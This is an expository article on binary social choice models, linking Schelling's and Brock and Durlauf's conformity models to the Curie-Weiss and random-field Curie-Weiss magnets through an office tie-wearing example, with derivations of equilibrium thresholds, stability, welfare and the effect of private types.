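# Phase transitions in models of binary social choice: conformity, private types and the Curie-Weiss analogy

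## What are the Curie-Weiss model and its random-field version, and why use them for social choice?

Models of binary social choice describe large populations in which each person picks one of two options and cares which option the others pick. Many of these models have the same equations as the Curie-Weiss model, a simplified description of how iron becomes magnetised. In that model, iron magnetises without an external field only below a certain temperature. The social models have a similar threshold. If the wish to conform is strong enough, a majority can sustain itself even when neither option is better.

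Suppose each employee in an office decides every morning whether to wear a tie. Some like ties, some dislike them, and most would rather not stand out. Let $x = +1$ mean wearing a tie and $x = -1$ mean not wearing one, and let $m$ be the average of all the choices. If 70 of 100 employees wear ties, $m$ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For one employee, the dislike of ties has strength 0.3 and matching a unanimous office is worth 1. The pull of the majority is then 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which outweighs the dislike, so this employee wears a tie. If the share of tie-wearers drops to 60%, the pull falls to 0.2 and this employee stops wearing one, which lowers $m$ slightly and weakens the pull on everyone else.

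The economist Thomas Schelling called such cases binary choices with externalities, meaning either-or decisions in which one person's choice affects another's payoff. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) points out that people can easily see how many colleagues regularly wear ties, but before a special ceremony it is hard to find out how many guests will come in black tie and how many in sneakers. In the second case people respond to a forecast of $m$, and most of the theory assumes that the forecast is correct.

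### The magnet

Picture a magnet as $N$ tiny compass needles, called spins, each of which can point only up ($x_i = +1$) or down ($x_i = -1$). In the Curie-Weiss model every spin interacts equally with every other spin, and the energy of a configuration, that is, of a complete list of who points where, is

$$E(x) = -\frac{J}{N}\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j \;-\; h\sum_i x_i .$$

Two spins that agree lower the energy by $J/N$, and two that disagree raise it by the same amount. Dividing by $N$ keeps the total pull on a single spin about the same size whether the magnet has a hundred spins or a million. The second term is the effect of a uniform magnetic field $h$, which favours the same direction for every spin. In *Curie-Weiss magnet*, Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski (2013) credit the mathematician Mark Kac with naming the model and call its unlimited range of interaction "clearly unphysical". The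 assumption is less strange for a population that follows opinion polls or a visible dress norm.

The energy alone does not determine which configuration occurs. As de Oliveira (2025), in *Origins of the Ising model*, stresses, a model of this kind also needs a probability rule, and the usual one is due to the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\beta E(x)} .$$

Here $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all $2^N$ configurations add up to one. For example, two spins with $J = 1$ and no field agree half the time at $\beta = 0$ (infinite temperature), 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and about 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

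With many spins, the number of configurations at each value of $m$ starts to matter. A magnet of 100 spins has one configuration with every spin up and about $10^{29}$ with an even split. When $\beta$ is small, $m$ stays near 0 because far more configurations are close to evenly split. When $\beta$ is large, the low energy of agreement outweighs this difference in number, and the magnet settles near one of two opposite values of $m$.

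The same distribution also arises from a model of opinion change that involves no physics. Dembo and Montanari (2009), in *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs*, start with $n$ people who each hold one of two opinions at random. At each step, one person, picked at random, looks at the balance of opinion among the others. A person in the minority switches. A person in the majority switches only with probability $e^{-2\beta|M|/n}$, where $|M|$ is the difference between the numbers of others holding each opinion. In a group of 100 split 70 to 30, a majority member switches with probability 0.46 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.10 at $\beta = 3$. Over time, the probability of any given pattern of opinions converges to the Curie-Weiss probability (with $J = 1$).

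### A separate field for each spin

So far all spins are alike, which suits a population without private tastes. The random-field version gives each spin a local field of its own:

$$E(x) = -\frac{J}{N}\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j \;-\; \sum_i (h + \varepsilon_i)\,x_i .$$

In the simplest case each $\varepsilon_i$ is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ with equal probability. Löwe, Meiners and Torres (2011), in *Large deviations principle for Curie-Weiss models with random fields*, treat this case and more general ones.

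The model now has two kinds of randomness. The local fields are drawn at random once and stay fixed, while the thermal noise keeps varying. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) make the same distinction for people in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, where noise that is constant in time represents differences between individuals and noise that varies in time makes individuals change state spontaneously. When someone decides whether to wear a tie, a dislike of ties that lasts for years is the first kind of noise, and a coffee stain that matters for one morning is the second.

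Two configurations with the same $m$ are equally probable in the plain model but not necessarily in the random-field model, as Löwe and colleagues note, because the local fields make the probability depend on *which* spins point up. If one employee likes ties and another dislikes them, the configuration in which only the first wears a tie is $e^{4\beta\varepsilon}$ times as probable as the reverse, or 3.3 times for $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, although $m$ is the same. So knowing that 60% of people are in favour is not enough to work out how many are acting against their own taste.

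### The correspondence and the notation

| Symbol | In the magnet | In the population | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | spin, up or down | one person's choice | tie or no tie |
| $m$ | magnetisation | average choice, from −1 to +1 | 0.4 when 70% wear ties |
| $J$ | coupling between spins | conformity strength | value of matching a unanimous office |
| $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ | random local field | private type; its size $\varepsilon$ is stubbornness | lasting taste for or against ties |
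| $h$ | uniform field | common bias | a manager who praises ties to everyone |
| $\beta$ | inverse temperature | inverse size of the choice noise | large if stains and late starts rarely decide the matter |

One formula connects the columns. Hold all the other spins fixed and compare the energy of spin $i$ pointing up with its energy pointing down. In a large magnet, the Gibbs rule then gives

$$P(x_i = +1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta(Jm + h + \varepsilon_i)}} .$$

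Economists derive the same expression from the logit model, in which a person takes whichever option has the higher benefit and part of that benefit is random. Gallo (2009), in *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction*, shows that the logit model has the same form as the statistical mechanics of non-interacting particles. The match is exact only if the random term follows a Gumbel distribution, which economists adopted mainly because it makes the algebra easy. Normally distributed noise gives a similar S-shaped curve but a different formula.

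For the tie-hater above, with $m = 0.4$, the formula gives a 55% chance of wearing a tie at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 10$. Since $\beta$ multiplies everything in the bracket, the parameters affect choices only through the products $\beta J$, $\beta h$ and $\beta\varepsilon$. With no types and no common bias, doubling the wish to conform therefore has the same effect on choices as halving the noise.

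Notation varies across the literature. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, whose model recurs throughout the subject, write $\varepsilon$ for the momentary random shock, as Gallo does. Below, $\varepsilon$ always means the size of the private type, and only $\beta$ describes the shocks. Löwe and colleagues write $h$ for the size of the random field, but here $h$ is the common bias.

### Equilibrium, fixed point and phase transition

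Suppose everyone expects the average choice to be $m$ and responds as well as possible. Their responses produce some new average, $R(m)$. For a population without private types, the formula above gives

$$R(m) = \tanh\big(\beta(Jm + h)\big),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. With types $\pm\varepsilon$, $R$ is the average of two such curves, one shifted to the left and one to the right. An equilibrium is a value of $m$ for which $R(m) = m$, so that the expectation comes true. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of $R$.

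The equilibria can be read from a graph with the expected average on the horizontal axis and the resulting average on the vertical axis. They are the points where the response curve crosses the diagonal, on which the two averages are equal. Kochmański and colleagues plot the case $h = 0$ for two strengths. At $\beta J = 0.9$ the curve is flatter than the diagonal and meets it only at $m = 0$. At $\beta J = 1.5$ the curve is steeper than the diagonal at $m = 0$, but it stays between $-1$ and $1$, so it bends back and crosses the diagonal again at about $m = 0.86$ and $m = -0.86$.

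Following the population step by step shows which crossings are stable. At $\beta J = 1.5$, an expected average of 0.2 leads to 0.29, then 0.41, then 0.55, and so on up to 0.86. The equilibrium at 0.86 is stable because the population returns to it after a small disturbance, but the one at 0 is unstable. At $\beta J = 0.9$, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.42, then 0.36, and eventually to 0, an even split.

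A phase transition is a sharp change in the state of a whole system as some condition varies smoothly. Water expands abruptly into steam at its boiling point, whereas the magnetisation of a magnet without an external field shrinks gradually to zero as the magnet warms. In binary choice models, a transition is continuous if new equilibria split off gradually from $m = 0$, and abrupt if they appear away from it. Only infinitely large systems have strictly sharp transitions. In a finite system, as Dembo and Montanari explain, the change happens smoothly within a window that narrows as the system grows.

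Physicists call a value of $m$ a phase only if the Gibbs probability concentrates on it in a very large magnet. Not every equilibrium of the choice model is a phase. At $\beta J = 1.5$, for example, the even split is still an equilibrium, but a large magnet almost never has $m$ near 0.

### How the magnet came to stand for people

The diagram of a curve and a line goes back to the French physicist Pierre Weiss. In *L'hypothèse du champ moléculaire et la propriété ferromagnétique* (1907), he supposed that the surrounding molecules act on each molecule like a uniform field proportional to the magnetisation. He found the possible magnetisations at the points where a curve meets a straight line, and ruled out zero with a small-disturbance argument. He then measured a sample of magnetite between −79 °C and 587 °C and found that only the coldest measurement deviated slightly from his curve.

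His molecules could point in any direction. Wilhelm Lenz introduced the two-valued spin in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising showed in 1925 that a chain of such spins, each interacting only with its neighbours, never magnetises without an external field. Rudolf Peierls proved in 1936 that a two-dimensional sheet can. The threshold therefore depends on who interacts with whom, which the Curie-Weiss model leaves out by assuming that everyone interacts with everyone.

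Social scientists arrived at similar ideas without starting from magnetism. Schelling's paper opens with an ice hockey player who told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did so because the others did. Schelling assumed that everyone faces the same payoffs and that only the number of people choosing each option matters. This is equivalent to equal coupling, without noise or private types. In 1974 the mathematician Hans Föllmer explicitly used Ising's model in a paper on random economies. He let the probability of each agent's preferences depend on the agent's neighbours, and showed that the state of the whole economy may then no longer follow from the characteristics of individuals.

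Physicists, meanwhile, were applying their ideas to social behaviour. Wolfgang Weidlich compared magnetic and opinion polarisation in the early 1970s, as Mullick and Sen (2025) recount in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*. Serge Galam also recalls, in *Sociophysics: a personal testimony*, an article by Callen and Shapiro on imitation among fish. Galam's own founding text, *Sociophysics* (Galam, Gefen and Shapir, 1982), applied Weiss's theory to a strike. Each worker's output runs from −1 (on strike) to +1 (full production), contact between workers acts as the coupling, and pay acts as the field. If contact is strong enough, the plant has two possible states, work and strike, and ending a strike takes more pay than would have prevented it.

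Galam and colleagues anticipated the objections that people are far more complex than particles, that people differ from one another, and that a society has too many relevant factors. They replied that physicists describe large systems with a few quantities even though the parts are complicated, and that many differences between the parts do not affect collective behaviour near a critical point. This reply shows that a simple model can work, but gives no reason to think that one would work for a given factory. Castellano and colleagues, who make a similar argument, concede that the charge of oversimplification is usually justified.

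Another weakness of the strike model is its central postulate that the plant as a whole settles where total dissatisfaction is least, even though no worker is trying to achieve that. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, first circulated in 1995, removed this difficulty by modelling people who act separately, each for their own benefit. Their model has several equilibria once social interactions pass a threshold. They also compared the result with what a planner choosing for everyone would do, a comparison that makes sense only if individual and collective interests can diverge.

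Private types were added in stages. In 1991 Galam and the psychologist Serge Moscovici gave each member of a discussion group a personal bias, to explain why groups often end up with more extreme views than their members held at first. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*, object that subjects in those experiments placed themselves on a scale of 15 positions, which two-valued spins represent badly. This objection is strong for opinions but much weaker for choices such as whether to wear a tie or a helmet, or how to vote. Later work, surveyed in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, used the random-field model to extend Brock and Durlauf's model to agents who differ.

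In all of these models people react to the present or to a single forecast. Mean field games, a theory that mathematicians and engineers developed from about 2006, let each member of a very large population plan ahead while responding only to the distribution of everyone else's states. *Polarization and coherence in mean field games driven by private and social utility* (Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti, 2021) studies the balance between conformism and stubbornness in such a game, with two opinions, a deadline, and a penalty for changing one's mind quickly.

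## When everyone is alike, how strong must conformity be for several equilibria to exist?

When nobody has a lasting taste for or against ties and neither option has a common advantage, several equilibria exist if and only if $\beta J > 1$. Brock and Durlauf derived this threshold from what each person gains from each option, so they needed no assumption about energy.

### From payoffs to an equation for the average

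Person $i$ values option $x$ at

$$V_i(x) = hx + Jx\,m_i + \eta_i(x).$$

The private part, $hx$, contains only the common bias, since everyone is alike. In the social part, $m_i$ is the average choice that person $i$ expects from the others, so $Jx\,m_i$ is positive when $x$ agrees with the expected majority. The shock $\eta_i(x)$ covers everything else that favours option $x$ when the choice is made. Only person $i$ knows the shocks $\eta_i(+1)$ and $\eta_i(-1)$.

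Person $i$ wears a tie if $V_i(+1)$ exceeds $V_i(-1)$, that is, if

$$2(h + Jm_i) > u_i, \qquad u_i = \eta_i(-1) - \eta_i(+1).$$

The probability of a tie is then the probability that $u_i$ falls below $2(h + Jm_i)$. In the logit model the two shocks are independent and each follows a Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\eta \le z) = \exp(-e^{-\beta z})$. To find the distribution of $u_i$, fix $\eta_i(+1)$ at some value $y$, take the probability that $\eta_i(-1)$ is at most $y + z$, and average over $y$. With the substitution $w = e^{-\beta y}$ the average becomes

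$$P(u_i \le z) = \int_0^\infty e^{-w}\,e^{-w e^{-\beta z}}\,dw = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}} .$$

This is the logistic distribution. Its standard deviation is $\pi/(\sqrt{3}\,\beta)$, or about $1.8/\beta$. Setting $z = 2(h + Jm_i)$ gives the logit formula for the probability of a tie, and subtracting the probability of no tie gives the expected choice:

$$ E(x_i) = \tanh\big(\beta(h + Jm_i)\big).$$

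The logit formula has predicted well where other people's choices matter little. Gallo reproduces a test by the economist Daniel McFadden on commuters in San Francisco. A logit model fitted before the BART rail system opened predicted that 6.3% would use it, and 6.2% did. The model was much worse at identifying the riders, and assigned only about 11 of the 39 BART riders in the sample to BART. Accuracy about shares matters more for an equation that depends only on the average choice.

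So far $m_i$ could be any forecast at all. Brock and Durlauf assume that forecasts are correct on average, so that $m_i$ equals the mean of the others' expected choices. In a population of identical people, everyone must then have the same expected choice. To see this, let $S$ be the sum of all $N$ expected choices. Person $i$ expects the average $(S - E(x_i))/(N-1)$ from the others, so

$$E(x_i) = \tanh\!\left(\beta h + \beta J\,\frac{S - E(x_i)}{N-1}\right).$$

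For a given $S$, the left side increases with $E(x_i)$ and the right side decreases, so only one value fits, and it is the same for every $i$. Calling it $m$ gives

$$m = \tanh\big(\beta(h + Jm)\big).$$

This is the Curie-Weiss equation.

It is less clear how employees would arrive at a correct forecast. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, offers two interpretations. People may be unable to see everyone's choice, because they all choose at once or the group is too large, so they rely on what they know about preferences in general. Or they may respond to a norm, the behaviour of a typical member, and ignore individual departures from it. Under either interpretation, when several equilibria exist, everyone has to expect the same one. Volpe points out that people who share a starting guess can each calculate the same equilibrium by repeatedly applying the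 response function, as long as that equilibrium is stable.

### A bonus and a penalty lead to the same choices

Conformity can also enter as a cost of standing out. In the version of the model that Blume, Brock and colleagues use, a person loses $\tfrac{J}{2}(x - m)^2$ by departing from the average. Since $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $x^2$ is always 1, and

$$-\frac{J}{2}(x - m)^2 = Jxm - \frac{J}{2}(1 + m^2).$$

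The last term does not depend on $x$, so it lowers the value of both options equally and the person makes the same choice as with the bonus $Jxm$. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether people in an office enjoy fitting in or fear standing out.

### The threshold without a common bias

With $h = 0$, the equation is $m = \tanh(\beta J m)$, and $m = 0$ always solves it. For any other solution, apply the inverse function artanh to both sides and divide by $m$:

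$$\beta J = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(m)}{m} = 1 + \frac{m^2}{3} + \frac{m^4}{5} + \dots$$

The right side is just above 1 when $m$ is close to 0, increases with $|m|$, and grows without limit as $|m|$ approaches 1. If $\beta J$ is at most 1, no nonzero $m$ satisfies the equation. If $\beta J$ is greater than 1, exactly one positive value does, and by symmetry so does its negative. Together with $m = 0$, these give three equilibria.

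Suppose an office of 100 is evenly split between people who wear ties and people who don't. If everyone comes to expect one more tie, $m$ rises by 0.02, and people's choices in response raise the expected number of ties by $\beta J$. Below the threshold, at $\beta J = 0.9$, this increase is smaller than the one people expected, while above it, at $\beta J = 1.5$, it is larger.

Blume and colleagues similarly explain that when $\beta$ is small, shocks decide the choices of much of the population, leaving too few people whose behaviour can shift with the majority for several equilibria to exist. The conformity required is considerable. At the threshold, going with a unanimous office rather than against it is worth $2J$, slightly more than the standard deviation of the shocks, which is about $1.8J$.

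Above the threshold, the majority grows quickly. Keeping only the first two terms of the series gives

$$m \approx \pm\sqrt{3(\beta J - 1)} .$$

This is the square-root law of the Curie-Weiss model. Kochmański and colleagues and *Lee-Yang theory of the Curie-Weiss model and its rare fluctuations* (2020) both give it with an extra factor that tends to 1 at the threshold. When $\beta J$ goes from 1.01 to 1.04, its distance from the threshold quadruples and $m$ roughly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.33. At $\beta J = 1.1$ the exact solution is already $m = 0.50$, so 75 employees in 100 make the same choice. The transition is continuous, but anyone who measured conformity coarsely could easily mistake it for a jump.

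### The effect of a common bias

Now let the manager praise ties to everyone, so that $h$ is positive. Applying artanh to both sides of the equilibrium equation and collecting the terms in $m$ gives

$$g(m) = \operatorname{artanh}(m) - \beta J m = \beta h .$$

The number of equilibria is the number of times the curve $g$ reaches the height $\beta h$. The slope of $g$ is $1/(1 - m^2) - \beta J$. If $\beta J$ is at most 1, $g$ always increases, from minus infinity to plus infinity, so there is one equilibrium whatever the bias.

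If $\beta J$ is greater than 1, the slope is zero at two points, $m = -s$ and $m = s$, where

$$s = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta J}} .$$

The curve rises until $m = -s$, falls until $m = s$, and then rises again. Its height at $-s$ is

$$H = \beta J s - \operatorname{artanh}(s),$$

and its height at $s$ is $-H$. A horizontal line at height $\beta h$ therefore crosses the curve three times if $\beta|h| < H$ and once if $\beta|h| > H$. When $\beta|h|$ equals $H$, the line touches the curve at one point and crosses it at another. Kochmański and colleagues derive the same expression for the limiting field of the magnet.

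For $\beta J = 1.5$, $s$ is 0.577 and $H$ is $0.866 - 0.658$, or about 0.208. Without a bias, the two lopsided equilibria are at about ±0.859, and in each of them 93% of the office makes the same choice. If the manager's praise amounts to $\beta h = 0.1$, the equilibria move to about 0.894, −0.206 and −0.801. An office in which almost nobody wears a tie can stay that way, with 10% wearing ties instead of 7%.

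As praise grows stronger and $\beta h$ rises to 0.208, the lower and middle equilibria merge at $m = -0.577$, where 21% wear ties. Once $\beta h$ exceeds 0.208, only the upper equilibrium is left, with 96% in ties, so a small further increase in praise takes the office from about one person in five wearing a tie to nearly everyone. Galam's strike model, in which ending a strike takes more pay than preventing it, depends on the same mechanism.

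The table gives $H$ for several strengths of conformity. To show how large each bias is, the last column gives the share of employees who would wear ties if they faced the bias $H$ but had no desire to conform.

| $\beta J$ | Outer equilibria without bias | Share in the majority | $H$ | Share choosing ties under bias $H$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.503 | 75% | 0.020 | 51% |
| 1.2 | ±0.659 | 83% | 0.056 | 53% |
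| 1.5 | ±0.859 | 93% | 0.208 | 60% |
| 2 | ±0.958 | 98% | 0.533 | 74% |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 99.7% | 1.303 | 93% |

Just above the threshold, a majority against ties is large but easily overturned. At $\beta J = 1.1$, it takes only an advantage for ties that would win over one employee in 100 if there were no pressure to conform. At $\beta J = 3$, a norm against ties can survive in an office where 93% would wear one if left to themselves. Blume and colleagues explain that a strong bias removes the extra equilibria because it settles the choices of so many people that the rest cannot sustain a majority on the other side.

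A bias also has unusually large effects *below* the threshold, where there is only one equilibrium. Differentiating the equilibrium equation shows that, starting from an even split, a small bias moves the average by

$$m \approx \frac{\beta h}{1 - \beta J} .$$

The factor $1/(1 - \beta J)$ is the sum of the successive rounds of influence, $1 + \beta J + (\beta J)^2 + \dots$. Without conformity, a bias of $\beta h = 0.01$ raises the share of people wearing ties from 50% to 50.5%. The same bias raises it to 54.9% when $\beta J = 0.9$, and to about 65% at the threshold $\beta J = 1$, where $m$ grows like the cube root of the bias. A large reaction to a small change in incentives is therefore weak evidence for several equilibria, since strong conformity below the threshold also produces it.

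### Which equilibria are stable

Volpe defines stability by applying the response function $R$ repeatedly, as happens when everyone expects today's average to equal yesterday's. When everyone is identical, a short argument shows where this process ends.

Let $m_-$, $m_*$ and $m_+$ be the three equilibria in increasing order. The response $R(m)$ is greater than $m$ exactly when $g(m) < \beta h$. From the shape of $g$, this holds below $m_-$ and between $m_*$ and $m_+$. If the average starts between $m_*$ and $m_+$, the next average is higher but still below $m_+$, because $R$ is increasing and $R(m_+) = m_+$. The sequence keeps rising without passing $m_+$, so it converges to an equilibrium, which must be $m_+$. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that sequences starting above $m_+$ also converge to $m_+$. Similarly, sequences starting below $m_*$ converge to $m_-$.

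The middle equilibrium is a tipping point. At $\beta J = 1.5$ and $\beta h = 0.1$ it lies at $m = -0.206$, which means 39.7% wearing ties. If people in the office expect 41%, the share climbs over many rounds to 95%, but if they expect 38%, it falls to 10%.

The speed of the process depends on the slope of the response curve. At an equilibrium $m$, this slope is $R'(m) = \beta J(1 - m^2)$, which is below 1 exactly when $m$ lies outside the interval from $-s$ to $s$. At $\beta J = 1.5$ without a bias, each round multiplies a small deviation from the even split by 1.5 and a small deviation from 0.859 by 0.39. At $\beta J = 1$ the slope at the even split is 1, and the population still returns there, but slowly. Starting from 0.5, the average is about 0.12 after 100 rounds, whereas at $\beta J = 0.9$ it would be practically zero.

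The average ends in the same place even if people don't all reconsider at once. If a tenth of the office reconsiders each day, the average moves a tenth of the way from $m$ to $R(m)$ each day, in the same direction as before but more slowly.

When people want to stand out, $J$ is negative and the response curve slopes downwards. It crosses the diagonal only once, so anti-conformity never creates several equilibria, however strong it is. Strong anti-conformity can still make the single equilibrium unstable, a possibility that Volpe examines for groups with mixed motives. At $\beta J = -1.5$ without a bias, an expected average of 0.2 leads to an actual average of −0.29, then 0.41, and eventually the office alternates between 93% and 7% in ties. Timing matters here, because if only a tenth of the office reconsiders each day, the swings die out and the office settles at an even split.

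### How well off people are in each equilibrium

For the model with a bonus, the average benefit in an equilibrium has a simple formula. The larger of two Gumbel variables also follows a Gumbel distribution, as Gallo's derivation of the logit model uses, and the mean of the larger benefit works out as

$$W = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(2\cosh(\beta(h + Jm))\big) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{2}{\sqrt{1 - m^2}},$$

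apart from a constant that is the same in all equilibria. The second form holds because $m = \tanh(\beta(h + Jm))$. Only the size of $m$ matters, so the most lopsided equilibrium is the best on average, and with a common bias this is always the one on the favoured side. With $J = 1$, $\beta = 1.5$ and $\beta h = 0.1$, $W$ is 1.00 when nearly everyone wears a tie and 0.80 when nearly everyone does not. The office can still remain in the worse equilibrium, because no employee gains by changing alone. Volpe adds a qualification: the ranking holds for averages, and no equilibrium is better for every single person, since someone with an extreme shock may prefer another one.

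The size of these gains depends on whether conformity is a bonus or a penalty, although people make the same choices in both cases. Without a bias, and again with $J = 1$ and $\beta = 1.5$, moving from the even split to a lopsided equilibrium raises the average benefit by 0.45 if conformity is a bonus. If it is a penalty, the gain is only 0.08, because the subtracted term $\tfrac{J}{2}(1 + m^2)$ also grows. A planner choosing for everyone might pick yet another average choice, because each employee ignores how wearing a tie affects colleagues' comfort.

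### What a large population adds

The equilibrium equation holds for expected choices in a group of any size. The size of the group determines how close the actual average comes to the expected one. Once everyone has formed the forecast $m$, the only thing that still varies between people is their private shocks, which are independent. The choices are then independent too, each with mean $m$ and variance $1 - m^2$, and the standard deviation of the realised average is

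$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - m^2}{N}} .$$

The random variation in the share of ties shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so in a large population the actual share almost exactly matches the forecast. At $\beta J = 1.5$, an office of 100 in the upper equilibrium has 93 ties on average, give or take 2.6. In a town of 10,000, the share is 92.9%, give or take a quarter of a percentage point.

In a small group, the observed average will often differ from the expected one, even when people's expectations are correct. This difference doesn't affect later choices if people respond to the forecast. If they respond instead to the previous round's count, the chance deviation carries into the next round, where it shrinks near a stable equilibrium and grows near an unstable one. Small groups also make conformity harder to estimate from data. Volpe shows that the observed average is a noisy stand-in for the expected one,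 and that studying more groups of the same size does not remove the resulting bias.

### Noise of a different shape

The value 1 for the threshold depends on the logistic shocks. For shocks with any other distribution function $F$ and density $f$, symmetric around zero, the equilibrium equation is

$$m = 2F\big(2(h + Jm)\big) - 1,$$

and without a bias the slope of the response curve at the even split is $4Jf(0)$. What counts is $f(0)$, the density of people who are almost indifferent between the options. If the density has a single peak at zero, the curve bends towards the horizontal on both sides of the even split, and three equilibria exist exactly when $J$ exceeds $1/(4f(0))$. Volpe's condition for a unique equilibrium is the same apart from the coding of the options as 0 and 1, which makes the strength of conformity four times as large.

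For logistic shocks with standard deviation $\sigma$, the threshold is $J = 0.55\sigma$. It rises to $0.63\sigma$ for normal shocks and $0.87\sigma$ for uniform shocks, because fewer people are near indifference under these distributions. An economist who knew the standard deviation of the shocks but not their distribution could therefore overestimate the required conformity by more than half.

The distribution of the shocks also affects how the new equilibria appear. With uniformly distributed shocks, the response curve is a straight line until it reaches unanimity. Once its slope passes 1, it meets the diagonal only at 0 and ±1, so the possible majority jumps from zero to unanimity instead of growing as a square root. The continuous transition of the Curie-Weiss model needs a response curve that bends gradually.

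For shocks with an arbitrary distribution, Blume and colleagues report a weaker result that Brock and Durlauf proved in later work. There is always a threshold for $\beta J$, which depends on the distribution, and above it there are *at least* three equilibria. If the density has two peaks, the response curve can bend several times and may then cross the diagonal more than three times.

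## What changes when people have fixed private types?

Suppose half the employees like ties and half dislike them, all with the same stubbornness $\varepsilon$. An even split can now arise because people dress as they please, and it takes more conformity to make that split unstable. If types are weak compared with the noise, a small majority appears and grows as $J$ increases, as it does when everyone is alike. If types are strong, large majorities become possible while the even split is still stable, and the office has five equilibria over a range of $J$.

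### Five equilibria without noise

The five equilibria are easiest to find when there are no shocks. Someone who likes ties then values option $x$ at $x(Jm + \varepsilon)$, and someone who dislikes them values it at $x(Jm - \varepsilon)$. The term in brackets is the person's pull towards a tie, and the person wears one if it is positive. Dai Pra and colleagues use the same payoff, with $J = 1$, as the final reward in their game.

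Take an office of 100, with 50 people of each type, $J = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

| Ties worn | $m$ | Pull on those who like ties | Pull on those who dislike them | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | yes |
| 65 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | no |
| 50 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | yes |
| 35 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | no |
| 0 | −1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | yes |

With 50 people in ties there is no majority to match, so everyone does best by wearing what they prefer. This holds for any positive $\varepsilon$ and any $J$, so everyone following their own type is always an equilibrium.

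When all 100 people wear ties, someone who dislikes ties still wears one, because matching the office matters more to them than the discomfort. That requires $\varepsilon < J$. If $\varepsilon$ were 1.2, this person would take the tie off even if no one else did. Unanimity would then no longer be an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium would be the even split.

When 65 people wear ties, the pull of the majority exactly cancels the dislike. The 50 people who dislike ties are then indifferent, and 15 of them wear one while 35 do not. Nobody gains by switching, so this too is an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If one more person puts on a tie, everyone who dislikes ties prefers to wear one, and the office moves to unanimity. If one person takes a tie off, everyone who dislikes ties prefers to go without, and the office returns to 50 ties. In general, this tipping point is at $m = \varepsilon/J$,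 where a fraction $\varepsilon/J$ of those who dislike ties wear one.

The even split is robust because the groups are the same size. In *Competing conventions*, Neary (2012) studies a game in which two groups prefer different actions and everyone interacts with everyone else. Agreement on either action is an equilibrium. Each group choosing its preferred action is also an equilibrium, but only if the smaller group's preference is strong enough. In the office, if 60 people like ties and 40 do not, dressing to taste gives $m = 0.2$, and the 40 keep going without ties only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $0.2J$.

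If people chose together, they would not necessarily dress to taste. In the even split everyone's payoff is $\varepsilon$, here 0.3. If everyone wears a tie, those who like ties get 1.3 and those who dislike them get 0.7, so both groups are better off. This holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $J/2$, or below $J/4$ if conformity is modelled as a penalty for standing out instead of a bonus for fitting in.

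### The equilibrium equation with noise

Now bring back the momentary shocks. For someone who likes ties, the type works exactly like a common bias of size $\varepsilon$, so the expected choice is $\tanh(\beta(Jm + \varepsilon))$. For someone who dislikes them it is $\tanh(\beta(Jm - \varepsilon))$. Each group makes up half the population, so in an equilibrium

$$m = \tfrac12\Big[\tanh\big(\beta(Jm + \varepsilon)\big) + \tanh\big(\beta(Jm - \varepsilon)\big)\Big].$$

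Collet and Kraaij (2017), in *Path-space moderate deviation principles for the random field Curie-Weiss model*, give the same equation for the magnet, in units where $J = 1$. They track a second quantity alongside $m$, the average agreement between spins and their local fields:

$$q = \tfrac12\Big[\tanh\big(\beta(Jm + \varepsilon)\big) - \tanh\big(\beta(Jm - \varepsilon)\big)\Big].$$

In the office, $(1+q)/2$ is the share of people who dress according to their own taste. In the even split, $q = \tanh(\beta\varepsilon)$, so when $\beta\varepsilon = 1$, 88% follow their taste and 12% go against it for reasons such as a stain or a late start. From here on, "the mixed equilibrium" means this even split, in which most but not all people follow their type.

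Collet, Dai Pra and Sartori (2009), in *A simple mean field model for social interactions*, reach almost the same equation from a model of opinions. Each person belongs to one of two reference groups, such as social classes or religious communities, and from time to time changes opinion, influenced by the group and the perceived average opinion. In equilibrium, the perceived majority is a fixed fraction of the real one, which multiplies $J$ in the equation by that fraction. If people perceive majorities at 80% of their true size, conformity has to be 25% stronger to produce the same equilibria.

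Both groups respond to the same overall average, so the next round's average depends only on the current one. As before, an equilibrium is therefore stable if the response curve $R$ has a slope below 1 there. Volpe proves that, for any number of types, the number of equilibria is odd except in borderline cases, and if several are stable, the number of unstable ones is at least one fewer.

### When the mixed equilibrium loses stability

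In an evenly split office, let everyone come to expect one more tie. When all employees were alike, their responses raised the expected number of ties by $\beta J$. With types, the slope of the response curve at $m = 0$ is

$$R'(0) = \beta J\big(1 - \tanh^2(\beta\varepsilon)\big) = \frac{\beta J}{\cosh^2(\beta\varepsilon)},$$

so the mixed equilibrium is unstable when

$$\beta J > \cosh^2(\beta\varepsilon).$$

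The right side is 1 without types, which is the Curie-Weiss threshold. It is 1.06 for $\beta\varepsilon = 0.25$, 1.27 for 0.5, 2.38 for 1 and 14.2 for 2. Mild tastes therefore hardly change the threshold, but strong ones keep the even split stable under much stronger conformity.

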